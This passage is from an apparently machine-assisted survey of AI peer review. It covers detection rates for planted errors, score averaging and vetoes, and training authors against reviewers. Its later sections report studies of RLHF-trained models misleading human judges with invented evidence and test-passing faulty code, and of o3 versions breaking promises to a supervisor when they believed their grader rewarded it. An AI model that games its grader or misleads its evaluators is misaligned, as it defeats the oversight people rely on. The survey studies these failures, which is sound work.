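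| Reviewer | One sentence | Checklist | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 / 63.9 | 68.9 / 76.1 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 / 43.9 | 52.5 / 65.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 / 11.1 | 20.9 / 48.9 | 37.3 / 51.1 |
| Claude Code | 28.8 / 34.4 | 53.1 / 66.7 | 61.0 / 73.3 |

The checklist accounted for most of the improvement, which suggests that many models can find these errors but don't check for them when simply asked for a review. In 2023, Liu and Shah also found that targeted questions produced more useful answers than a request to write a review.

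The checklist also made reviewers raise more false objections. In astrophysics, 17 to 27 percent of the three general-purpose models' objections were wrong with the checklist, compared with 1 to 9 percent with the one-sentence request and 3 to 6 percent with the full instructions. Most of the extra mistakes were about mathematics. The full instructions may have led to fewer false objections than the checklist because they explained how to confirm a suspected error, but they had no such advantage in machine learning.

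Access to tools helped only when the instructions led the model to use them. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could also run code, open files and download papers. Given the one-sentence request, it only read the astrophysics papers and replied, and it found fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.7 did without tools. Given the full instructions, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers, and it found 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors and 16 more of the mathematical ones than the same model without tools. Tools brought no clear gain on the machine-learning papers, which contained fewer equations.

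Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did. Skepthical has to download them, and in astrophysics it found 47 percent of the citation errors, compared with 27 percent for Claude Code. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, partly because more of the citation errors there were easy to spot without opening the source, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that the larger share of easy errors explains about a quarter of the models' improvement from astrophysics to machine learning. The rest came from higher detection rates for every kind of citation error, probably because the models know the machine-learning literature better.

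Compulsory retrieval therefore helps most when the reviewer doesn't know the literature, but it covers only the claims the system selects for checking. Skepthical checks at most 13 claims per paper, and when its citation module missed an error, it was usually because the module had never selected the claim.

These extra steps did not make Skepthical a much better reviewer overall. GPT-5.5 with the checklist found 68.9 percent of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1 percent in machine learning, and Skepthical's lead of less than two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Skepthical was better at finding errors in citations and general text in astrophysics, while GPT-5.5 was better at finding errors in numbers and mathematics. Skepthical takes about 24 minutes and costs $2.41 per paper, while a single model with the full instructions takes roughly two minutes and costs $0.55. An editor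 worried mainly about misused sources might find the extra time and money worthwhile.

### Information that is missing

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting sentences. GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, caught 71, the most of any single system. Reviewer3, a commercial service, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

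In one case, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader could not rule out that they had tried many measures and published only the one that worked. No system raised this possibility, though a careful referee could have asked whether any measures went unreported.

Omissions are hard to find because nothing on the page is wrong. A reviewer can catch an altered number by comparing it with another number, but it can notice a missing control group only if it knows the study needed one. Litvak cites an earlier test in which models often failed to identify deleted text even when given both the original document and the shortened one.

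Specific questions might help AI reviewers catch predictable omissions. Liu and Shah took 119 "yes" answers that authors had given on a conference's reporting checklist and asked GPT-4 the same questions about the relevant sections of the papers. GPT-4 answered 86.6 percent correctly and disagreed with three-quarters of the authors' wrong answers. But a checklist covers only what its writers thought to ask. It could prompt a reviewer to look for a statement about unreported measures, but it is less likely to include the control that a particular experiment needs.

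### Reading one passage at a time

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested whether a model finds more errors when it works through a paper in stages. OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, splits a paper into passages and reviews them in order, comparing each with the surrounding passages and with a running summary of the definitions, assumptions and claims so far. It can therefore detect that a claim on page 12 conflicts with an assumption on page 3 without searching the whole paper again.

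The table compares GPT-5.5 working within this system with GPT-5.5 reviewing a whole paper in one pass. It covers 24 papers from eight fields, from genomics to pure mathematics.

| Planted error | One pass | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or misinterpreted experiments | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning in proofs | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small edits to equations | 45.8% | 47.3% |
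| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The improvement was almost entirely in experiments, claims and reasoning. The running summary may explain this, because a reviewer often needs context from elsewhere in the paper to see that a claim is false, but can usually spot a wrong sign from the equation alone. However, Nguyen and colleagues think such systems do better mainly because they make more comments, which gives them more chances to mention an error.

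The results also varied widely between fields. The passage-by-passage system found 92 percent of the errors in econometrics papers but only 46 percent in computational complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science.

Nguyen and colleagues did not count false objections in this test, but they run OpenAIReview as a public website where users can vote on its comments. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A model sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason and classed 39 percent as false alarms, 17 percent as trivial and 15 percent as unreasonable demands for detail. Users voted on only 2.5 percent of the comments they saw, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

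### Pooling different reviewers

Combining several models raises the detection rate further. Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview with six models, which together found 83.3 percent of the errors, compared with 71.6 percent for GPT-5.5 alone. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, 20 more than the best one alone. Running the same model three times did not uncover any more errors, so the gain seems to come from differences between models.

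Different models miss many of the same errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of six models, the weakest missed 67 percent of the errors and the strongest missed 28 percent. If the models' misses had been independent, multiplying the six miss rates shows that all six would have missed less than 1 percent of the errors. All six missed about 17 percent. When several AI reviewers agree that a paper is sound, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they made independent mistakes.

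Systems that work differently may complement one another better than similar ones. In astrophysics, Skepthical and Claude Code found the same citation errors hardly more often than chance would predict. They detected 47 and 27 percent of the errors, so together they should find about 61 percent.

Pooling also multiplies the comments someone has to read. The eleven systems in Litvak's results table made 3,641 comments on ten papers, though many were presumably duplicates. The commercial tool Refine caught more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system did, but it cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

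Nguyen and colleagues found that human and AI reviewers often comment on different parts of a paper. They compared the official reviews of 70 machine-learning papers with comments from three AI systems. On average, people and AI both commented on about 7 paragraphs of a paper, only the AI systems commented on another 15, and only people commented on another 9. People wrote 39 percent of all the comments but 80 percent of those about novelty or the paper as a whole, while the AI systems concentrated on technical details. The low overlap is a good reason not to treat an AI review as a replacement for a human one, though it does not show which comments were right.

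### Errors that real authors made

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 29 real errors from SPOT, all in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 percent of them in a single pass. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model in several stages, found 89.7 percent.

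The tool first divides a paper into sections by theme and gives more computation to the difficult ones. Separate agents then examine each section, with access to the full paper. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web for signs that an objection is invented. In one mathematics paper, the single-pass review accepted a false claim, while the staged system constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

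Jayaram and colleagues explain why they did not simply run the model many times. If each run raises ten objections and has a 10 percent chance of finding the one critical error, ten independent runs have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding it at least once, but they also produce about 100 objections for someone to check. The final stage of Google's tool is meant to shorten that list.

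The result is impressive, but every paper in the test contained an error, and Jayaram and colleagues do not report how many false objections the tool raised. They had offered an earlier version of the tool to authors submitting to two computer science conferences. More than 90 percent of survey respondents found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56 percent at one conference and 65 percent at the other said it was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can dismiss a false objection quickly because they know their own work, but an editor might not be able to.

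Results in economic theory are less encouraging. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes a summary by Alexis Akira Toda, who asked several AI systems to check four published papers containing errors that Toda had helped to identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the corrections may have been in some models' training data, which should have made the task easier.

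### Errors that make a conclusion wrong

Most of these errors leave a contradiction or an impossible statement in the text, but a wrong conclusion may leave neither, because it can rest on a missing control or a bad inference. The table shows the highest detection rate reported for each kind of error, including results from ProReviewer, an AI reviewer described in *ProReviewer* (2026).

| Kind of error | Test | Highest detection rate |
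|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers | Zubeldia and colleagues | 91% in astrophysics, 96% in machine learning |
| Altered mathematics | Zubeldia and colleagues | 90% in astrophysics, 91% in machine learning |
| Small edits to equations | Nguyen and colleagues | 47% |
| Flawed or misinterpreted experiments | Nguyen and colleagues | 85% |
| False claims | Nguyen and colleagues | 83% |
| Broken reasoning in proofs | Nguyen and colleagues | 70% |
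| Errors that undermine a main claim | Xi and colleagues | 39% within ten guesses |
| Altered results, conclusions or findings | *ProReviewer* | 27% |

The table doesn't consistently show that AI reviewers are good at arithmetic and bad at judging arguments. GPT-5.5 found far more false claims than edited equations in Nguyen and colleagues' test, but it did very well on equations in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have hurt their performance most on equations. They also planted a median of 46 errors per paper, compared with 4 per copy in the other test, so a reviewer had to make many comments to mention them all.

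The high rates for claims and experiments are less reassuring given how explicit some of the errors were. Nguyen and colleagues' examples include a statement that a p-value of 0.20 is strong evidence of an effect, and an admission that researchers ran an experiment several times and reported the best run. A second model kept a planted error only if the paper contradicted it elsewhere or the flaw was evident from the sentence itself. This made the test fair, because a reviewer always had enough information to find the error. A reviewer of a real paper may not, since authors who report their best run rarely say so.

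The *ProReviewer* test used errors closer to the ones that concern us here. It took 115 of the papers that Dycke and Gurevych had altered to break the link between evidence and claims. A system got credit if it mentioned the error among the paper's weaknesses. ProReviewer found 27 percent of the errors, and AI-Scientist-v2, which ran on a much larger model, found 21 percent. AI-Scientist-v2 found about a quarter of the altered results and conclusions, but only 9 percent of the altered findings, which are the claims a paper announces as its contribution. Two other systems had the same weakness.

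A possible explanation is that the conflicting passages are far apart. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) distinguishes errors visible within one section from those visible only when a reader compares distant parts of a paper. An inflated finding in the abstract looks reasonable until the reviewer compares it with a table many pages later. The invented honesty paper has this kind of error.

Stronger models would probably do better on these papers, because ProReviewer runs on a small model with 8 billion parameters and Xi and colleagues tested models from 2025. For *SciReview*, a test presented at ICML in 2026, experts planted plausible conceptual errors in research texts and excluded simple factual mistakes. GPT-5.4 found 62 percent of the errors on average. When a single false objection disqualified a review, GPT-5.4's score dropped to 10 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45 percent. GPT-5.4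 seems to have found many of the errors by raising many objections, including false ones, which would be a serious drawback in a reviewer that decides whether to reject a paper.

Zubeldia and colleagues provide some further evidence. They planted blatant errors in the general text, including sweeping generalisations and abstracts that contradicted the body, and the more capable reviewers found on average 69 percent of them in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. However, one of the generalisations extended a result about a single kind of system to "all classes of compact binary inspirals", whatever their mass. The honesty paper's overclaim is less conspicuous than that, because its method did raise the average and the abstract only leaves out where the gain came from.

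A missing control is probably even harder to detect. Suppose the chatbot in the honesty paper had been tested only on practised questions. The table would then agree with the abstract, and a reviewer could object only by thinking of a test that was never run. Zubeldia and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't cover missing controls, inadequate experiments or matters of interpretation. Litvak's deletions are the closest thing to a test of whether reviewers notice a missing control, and some were missed by every system.

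A tester could adapt the method by taking papers that include a necessary control, deleting every trace of it, and counting how often reviewers ask for it. AI reviewers request extra experiments freely, so the tester would also need to count how often they ask for the control when reviewing the intact papers.

A reviewer may find an error but not report it. The *ProReviewer* paper describes failures in which the system recorded an error in its own log but left it out of the final review.

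## Why a reviewer can notice a flaw and still accept the work

Even an error mentioned in the final review may not change the verdict. Many review forms require several scores, which a formula or a person then turns into a decision, and high scores for everything else can outweigh a low score for soundness.

### How averaging hides a fatal flaw

Suppose an AI reviewer notices that the gain in the invented honesty paper disappears on new questions, and scores the paper out of 10.

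| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 8 |
| Clarity | 9 |
| Significance | 8 |
| Experiments | 8 |
| Soundness | 3 |
| Average | 7.2 |

If papers need an average score of 6, this one passes. It would pass even with a 0 for soundness, because the average would still be 6.6. The other four scores average 8.25, so its 3 for soundness would bring the weighted average below 6 only if soundness counted for more than about 43 percent of the total. A rule that rejects any paper with a soundness score below 4 would reject it.

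Averaging scores makes sense when one quality can make up for another, as a good idea can for clumsy writing. Novelty and significance can't make up for unsoundness. The paper earned its 8 for significance because a method that made chatbots more honest would matter, but the paper hasn't shown that its method does this.

A commercial reviewing system called AIPR uses a weighted average. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, gives the formula, in which every score runs from 0 to 100:

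overall = (4 × novelty + 2 × rigour + 4 × applicability + 1 × clarity + 0.5 × citations) / 11.5

Rigour, the closest of these to soundness, carries 17 percent of the weight. If the honesty paper scored 30 for rigour, 90 for clarity and 80 for everything else, its overall score would be 72. Georgantas tested the system on 300 ICLR submissions, half of which the conference had rejected. A score of 72 would have put the honesty paper in the highest-scoring group, only 18 percent of which had been rejected.

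The formula worked fairly well on ordinary submissions. An accepted paper outscored a rejected one about 82 percent of the time, and the conference had rejected 90 percent of the lowest-scoring group. One reason may be that the separate scores tended to rise and fall together, so a paper with four high scores and one very low one was probably unusual. Polished work with a false conclusion is likely to have that profile. Georgantas, who founded AIPR and sells it, calls a high score for a weak paper the dangerous error, and recommends using the system only to flag weak submissions for a person to recheck.

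Averaging across reviewers can hide a flaw in the same way. If two reviewers miss the flaw and each give the paper an 8, and a third catches it and gives a 3, the average is 6.3 and the paper passes.

### Comments that don't match the score

Some reviewers give a single overall score without using a formula, and that score can still fail to match their comments. On the 50 ICLR submissions that Fichtl and colleagues studied, GPT-5 raised 52 percent of the weaknesses that the human reviewers listed between them, while a single human reviewer raised 27 percent of those listed by the others. Yet GPT-5 gave the papers an average score of 6.8, compared with 4.3 from the human reviewers.

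GPT-5 covered more weaknesses largely because its reviews were longer, but it didn't favor trivial points over serious ones. Across the ICLR papers and 31 from the journal *Nature Communications*, it raised 46 percent of the human reviewers' concerns classed as essential and only 12 percent of the minor ones.

The system completed the ICLR review form one field at a time, with its earlier answers in view, so GPT-5 probably had its own list of weaknesses available when it chose a score. It also tended to propose a remedy for every weakness, which may help explain the mismatch, since a fatal flaw with a remedy looks like something to fix in the next draft. Llama 4 Scout, an open model in the same study, scored papers even more generously. It gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected ones 8.03, and 47 of its 50 reviews contained phrases such as "highly recommend".

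Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *BadScientist* that AI reviewers often gave passing scores to fabricated papers despite raising integrity concerns about them.

### High ratings for weak papers

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* compares GPT-5-mini's ratings with human ratings of 1,441 papers submitted to ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The model's average was 6.86 and the human average was 5.70. The difference was largest for papers that people had rated poorly. The model rated ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 about 2.5 points higher than people did, and those with a human average of 7.5 about 0.3 points lower.

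A second group of human reviewers would probably have produced some of this pattern too. Papers with very low averages often had harsh reviewers as well as real faults, so new ratings will tend to be higher. But the luck of which reviewers a paper gets doesn't explain why the model's ratings were more than a point higher overall.

The researchers also calculated that 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers would have passed if the model's ratings had decided acceptance with a cut-off of 5. This overstates the difference between the model and human reviewers, because the cut-off is low. The researchers chose it so that at least 95 percent of papers accepted as posters, the ordinary kind of acceptance, would pass on human ratings, and many rejected papers presumably would too.

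Stricter instructions lowered the model's ratings but did not make it much more likely to reject a paper. The table shows its ratings under three conditions. In the first, the model compared each submission with reference papers that had received the same rating from every human reviewer.

| Condition | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Rated 6 | Rated 8 | Rated 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given reference papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 82% |
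| No reference papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 97% |
| Told to be tough | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 80% |

The average rating is about 6.8 in the first row and 5.8 in the last, which is close to the human average. But the share of papers rated 6 or higher is almost the same in both rows, because the model, when told to be a tough evaluator, mostly gave a 6 where it had otherwise given an 8. Anyone who compared only the averages might wrongly think the instruction had fixed the leniency.

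Newer models differ a great deal in how leniently they rate papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers, sampled across acceptance tiers at NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most of the models gave higher ratings than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B exceeded the human average by 1.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 rated the ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did. The paper concludes that models systematically overrate weaker submissions, but its main results break the gap down by model and conference instead of by tier, so they are better evidence that leniency depends on the model.

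In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which 100 had been rejected. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers a median rating of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6, the same as the human reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave rejected papers a median of 6 and accepted papers a median of 8, and it gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. An editor could partly correct for this by raising the acceptance threshold, since Gemini still tended to rate accepted papers higher.

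All three studies measure AI ratings against human ratings or conference decisions. Conferences reject some sound papers for being dull and accept some unsound ones, so a model that matches human ratings may share the reviewers' mistakes about soundness.

### What a veto would cost

A veto prevents high scores elsewhere from making up for a fatal flaw, but it also lets one mistaken objection get a good paper rejected. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, 200 of them unsound, and all are polished enough to pass on their average scores. An AI reviewer reports a fatal flaw in 70 percent of the unsound papers and in some of the sound ones. The last row of the table adds a person who checks every reported flaw, confirming 90 percent of the real ones and dismissing 80 percent of the false ones.

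| Rule | Unsound papers rejected | Sound papers rejected | Unsound share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Veto, false flaw reported in 10% of sound papers | 140 | 80 | 8% |
| Veto, false flaw reported in 30% of sound papers | 140 | 240 | 10% |
| The same, with a person checking each flaw | 126 | 48 | 9% |

In the third row, nearly two-thirds of the papers the veto rejects are sound. The check removes most of those wrong rejections and lets through only 14 more unsound papers, but someone has to examine 380 reported flaws.

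Giving every reviewer a veto makes false rejections more common. If three reviewers each report a false flaw in 10 percent of sound papers, and their mistakes are independent, 27 percent of sound papers will receive at least one veto.

Mistaken objections are common in real reviews. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines 23,215 criticisms of the soundness of 989 ICLR submissions, 62 percent written by people and the rest by an AI model. GPT-5.4 assessed each criticism, and on a sample it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. It rated 45 percent of the criticisms as resting on a wrong or uncertain premise, 28 percent as correct but minor, and 27 percent as correct and raising at least a moderate concern about a main claim or its evidence.

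That last group averages about six criticisms per paper, although some are presumably duplicates. A rule that rejected every paper with a correct and substantial criticism would probably reject most submissions, including many good ones. A workable veto needs a stricter test, such as whether the flaw leaves the main finding without support. The flat row in the honesty paper's table would meet that test, but a missing comparison with one rival method often would not.

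Reviewers can become more selective about what they report, but they may miss more real flaws. Ryu and colleagues trained a small model, also called PaperCritic, to criticise only a paper's soundness and give no overall score. They measured precision, the share of its criticisms that were both correct and substantial, and recall, the share of known correct and substantial criticisms that it raised.

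| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 74% |
| PaperCritic | 47% | 51% |
| PaperCritic, trained without a reward for recall | 65% | 10% |

Correct but minor criticisms also lower Claude's precision, so low precision doesn't mean that most of its criticisms were false. But an editor who treated each one as grounds for rejection would usually be wrong. The version of PaperCritic in the last row would be a safer basis for a veto, but it misses nine in ten of the known problems.

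A veto based on a score also depends on the reviewer being willing to give a low one. GPT-5-mini seldom rated a paper below 5, even when told to be tough. A reviewer that scored soundness this way could describe the flat row accurately, still give the honesty paper a 5 for soundness, and never trigger a veto set at 4. An editor could instead base the veto on the objection, by asking which claim it threatens and whether that claim would survive if the objection were correct. PaperCritic's training used two similar scales, one for how directly a criticism challenges a main claim and one for how seriously it undermines that claim.

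### Who makes the decision

The three designs treat correct and mistaken objections differently.

| Design | Effect of a correct, fatal objection | Effect of a mistaken objection | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | Lowers the average, often not by enough | Usually small | AIPR, to sort submissions before a person decides |
| Veto for fatal flaws | Rejects the paper | Rejects a sound paper unless someone checks | Apparently no venue yet |
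| AI comments without a score | Depends on whether a person recognises it | A person can dismiss it | AAAI's 2026 conference; journals of the American Economic Association |

No major venue appears to decide acceptance by averaging AI scores. At ICLR, human reviewers rate each paper, and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, makes the decision. Averaging without a human check is more of a concern in training AI models, where a judge's weighted score can be used directly as the reward.

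Jiang and colleagues propose a softer veto for conferences that use AI reviewers. A flag for integrity concerns would block a paper's acceptance unless a senior reviewer overrode it, and the paper's authors could appeal. This would limit the harm from false flags but give senior reviewers more work.

The AI reviews at AAAI's 2026 conference carried no score, and AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) states that humans make all the decisions. AAAI also used AI to summarise the reviewers' discussions for senior committee members, pointing out where reviewers agreed and disagreed. This design keeps an inflated AI score out of the decision, but a busy committee can easily pass over the comments. In the survey by Biswas and colleagues, 46.6 percent of committee members said the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but few said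 it had changed their evaluation. Some of those concerns may have been minor, and others may have applied to papers the committee already meant to reject.

Other conferences let reviewers use AI privately and hold them responsible for the result. *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from the quantum information conference QIP, requires reviewers to disclose their use of AI, verify any analysis they rely on, and take responsibility for every score and recommendation. A lenient model could still influence those scores. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* cites a study of ICLR in which AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.14 points higher than other reviews of the same papers.

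Fichtl and colleagues suggest that reviewers form their own opinion before they read the AI's comments, so that its view doesn't become their starting point. An editor could go further and, before accepting a paper, require a written answer to any AI comment that threatens the main finding. For the honesty paper, the editor would have to explain how the training can make chatbots more honest in general if their honesty on new questions stayed at 60 percent.

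## Authors trained to satisfy the reviewer, and critics that argue against them

A reviewer's blind spots do more harm when the author can learn them. If developers train an AI author on a reviewer's verdicts, training rewards whatever the reviewer accepts, including work with errors it misses. One proposed remedy is to have a second model argue against the author.

### The errors that approval leaves behind

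Suppose AI agents write 1,000 research drafts and 300 of them reach a wrong conclusion. A reviewer rejects 80 percent of the wrong drafts and 5 percent of the right ones. It accepts the 60 wrong drafts whose errors it missed, along with 665 right ones, so about 8 percent of the accepted drafts are wrong, down from 30 percent before review.

A second reviewer with the same blind spots would catch none of the 60 that the first missed. An equally skilled reviewer with independent blind spots would catch 48, leaving 12. Real pairs of AI reviewers probably fall in between, since different models miss many of the same errors.

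So far the reviewer has only selected among drafts, but training the author to satisfy the reviewer also changes what the author writes. The author can avoid rejection by getting the answer right or by making a kind of error the reviewer doesn't notice, and it earns the same reward either way. Suppose training eliminates all 240 errors the reviewer used to catch, but half of those drafts now contain a hidden error instead. Including the errors it already missed, the reviewer now accepts all 180 wrong drafts.

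| | Drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Wrong share of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained author, one reviewer | 725 | 60 | 8% |
| Untrained author, second reviewer with the same blind spots | 725 | 60 | 8% |
| Untrained author, second reviewer independent | 644 | 12 | 2% |
| Trained author, original reviewer only | 959 | 180 | 19% |
| Trained author, independent reviewer added after training | 776 | 36 | 5% |

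After training, 82 percent of the author's drafts are right, up from 70, but an accepted draft is more than twice as likely to be wrong as before. The even split is only an assumption, but accepted drafts become less reliable than they were before training if more than about 19 of the 240 caught errors turn into hidden ones.

The last row gives a reason to keep one reviewer out of training. Because its blind spots haven't influenced the author, this reviewer can still catch errors that the author learned to hide from the reviewer used in training.

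### Training on people's approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in people who judged the work of small language models. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers typically train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train a language model to earn high rewards from it.

One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Another wrote computer programs and was rewarded when they passed two simple tests, because people who checked programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Human judges had three minutes to assess an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to assess a program, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

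| Task and source of the reward | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These percentages cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Across all the work, people's approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved.

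The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Training had changed the kind of mistake the model made. The untrained model sometimes supported a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 27 percent of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent.

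Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The models were tiny by current standards. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more errors, though a conference referee with five papers to read is short of time too.

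### Models that side with their grader

In that experiment, training could favour persuasive mistakes even if the models had no information about their evaluators. Newer models sometimes reason explicitly about whoever is grading them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader also change its behaviour.

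The researchers used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers used documents instead of a prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised it as a test.

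Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A tester who watched only that copy would probably have called it honest.

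The tendency to side with the grader on harmless choices of coding style also rose during training, though its strength varied between tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the study, describes a simpler case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

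These versions of o3 hadn't received the safety training that released models get, so they don't show how often released models behave this way. The experiments didn't involve research papers either. But a model that aims to satisfy its grader has a reason to look for errors the grader will accept, and it may behave well in tests for the same reason.

### Why safety research may be hard to check

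Bowkis and colleagues argue that the same selection could corrupt safety research done by AI agents, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They start from a developer's need to know, before releasing a model, how likely it is to be pursuing a hidden goal. The developer can't safely find out by releasing the model and watching it, so researchers use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and must judge how much it shows. These judgements are hard-to-supervise tasks.

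If developers train agents on human approval of such judgements, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people approve. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A reviewer used to human mistakes might never think to check the file name. Agents also produce research quickly, so reviewers may have less time for each paper.

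Even when each paper states its own uncertainty correctly, a reader can reach the wrong conclusion by combining the papers as though they were independent. Suppose ten papers each report evidence that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all ten will mislead only about once in ten million cases. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10 percent chance of being false. If a false theory makes every paper misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10 percent. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions that nobody has written down.

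In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't count on this, because the experiment that exposes the error may be the release of a dangerous model.

The step about approval has the best experimental support, although Wen and colleagues tested it on tasks with known answers. The step about shared assumptions is mostly arithmetic, but nobody knows how strongly the errors of real agents are correlated. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect undetected errors, but it doesn't establish how common or serious they will be.

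### More hopeful views

A year earlier, Carlsmith had argued in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people can check much of this research well enough. The essay distinguishes three kinds of work: trying to raise a number, such as a benchmark score; normal science, where people check hypotheses against experiments or proofs; and conceptual research, where they can do little except think. People have a poor record of settling conceptual questions but a good record in normal science, which is where Carlsmith places much of safety research. Agents could do the normal science first and use it to study how to evaluate the rest.

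Carlsmith also points out that companies will want to solve evaluation problems in many fields, because these problems slow down commercially valuable automation. Carlsmith grants that this is only partly reassuring, since mistakes may matter less in those fields and safety research may be harder to judge.

Leike (2026), who works at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that developers don't have to align a superintelligence directly. Leike thinks they need a model that is about as good as people at safety research and that they can trust to do it, and that people can still read and understand work at that level. Leike suggests that a model with poor research judgement can compensate by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results many times. Leike also admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite focusing its research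 on supervising such tasks for much of 2025.

Optimists now have some evidence from work where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had agents develop training methods against ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five public tests per fault. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The agents' methods outperformed experienced researchers' ideas on all seven faults for which researchers had proposed any. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

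The paper contrasts its tasks, where a benchmark determines whether a method works, with the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues, where a fallible person judges. However, when agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise, apparently because they had learned to satisfy that test. The breadth of the tests was therefore important to the paper's success.

Bowkis and colleagues answer that training on a measurable stand-in is only as good as the measure. If honesty tests don't capture honesty, an agent that learns to predict their results hasn't learned to recognise an honest model. They also doubt that developers can isolate the difficult judgements. An agent searching for dangerous behaviour decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results, even though the task looks like routine programming. Leike's replications would catch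 accidental errors, but if the same model repeats an experiment with the same mistaken assumption, it will probably get the same wrong answer.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of safety research has a reliable test. Carlsmith's plan looks reasonable for the part that does, but someone still has to find a way to recognise good judgement in the rest.

### Predicting what researchers approve

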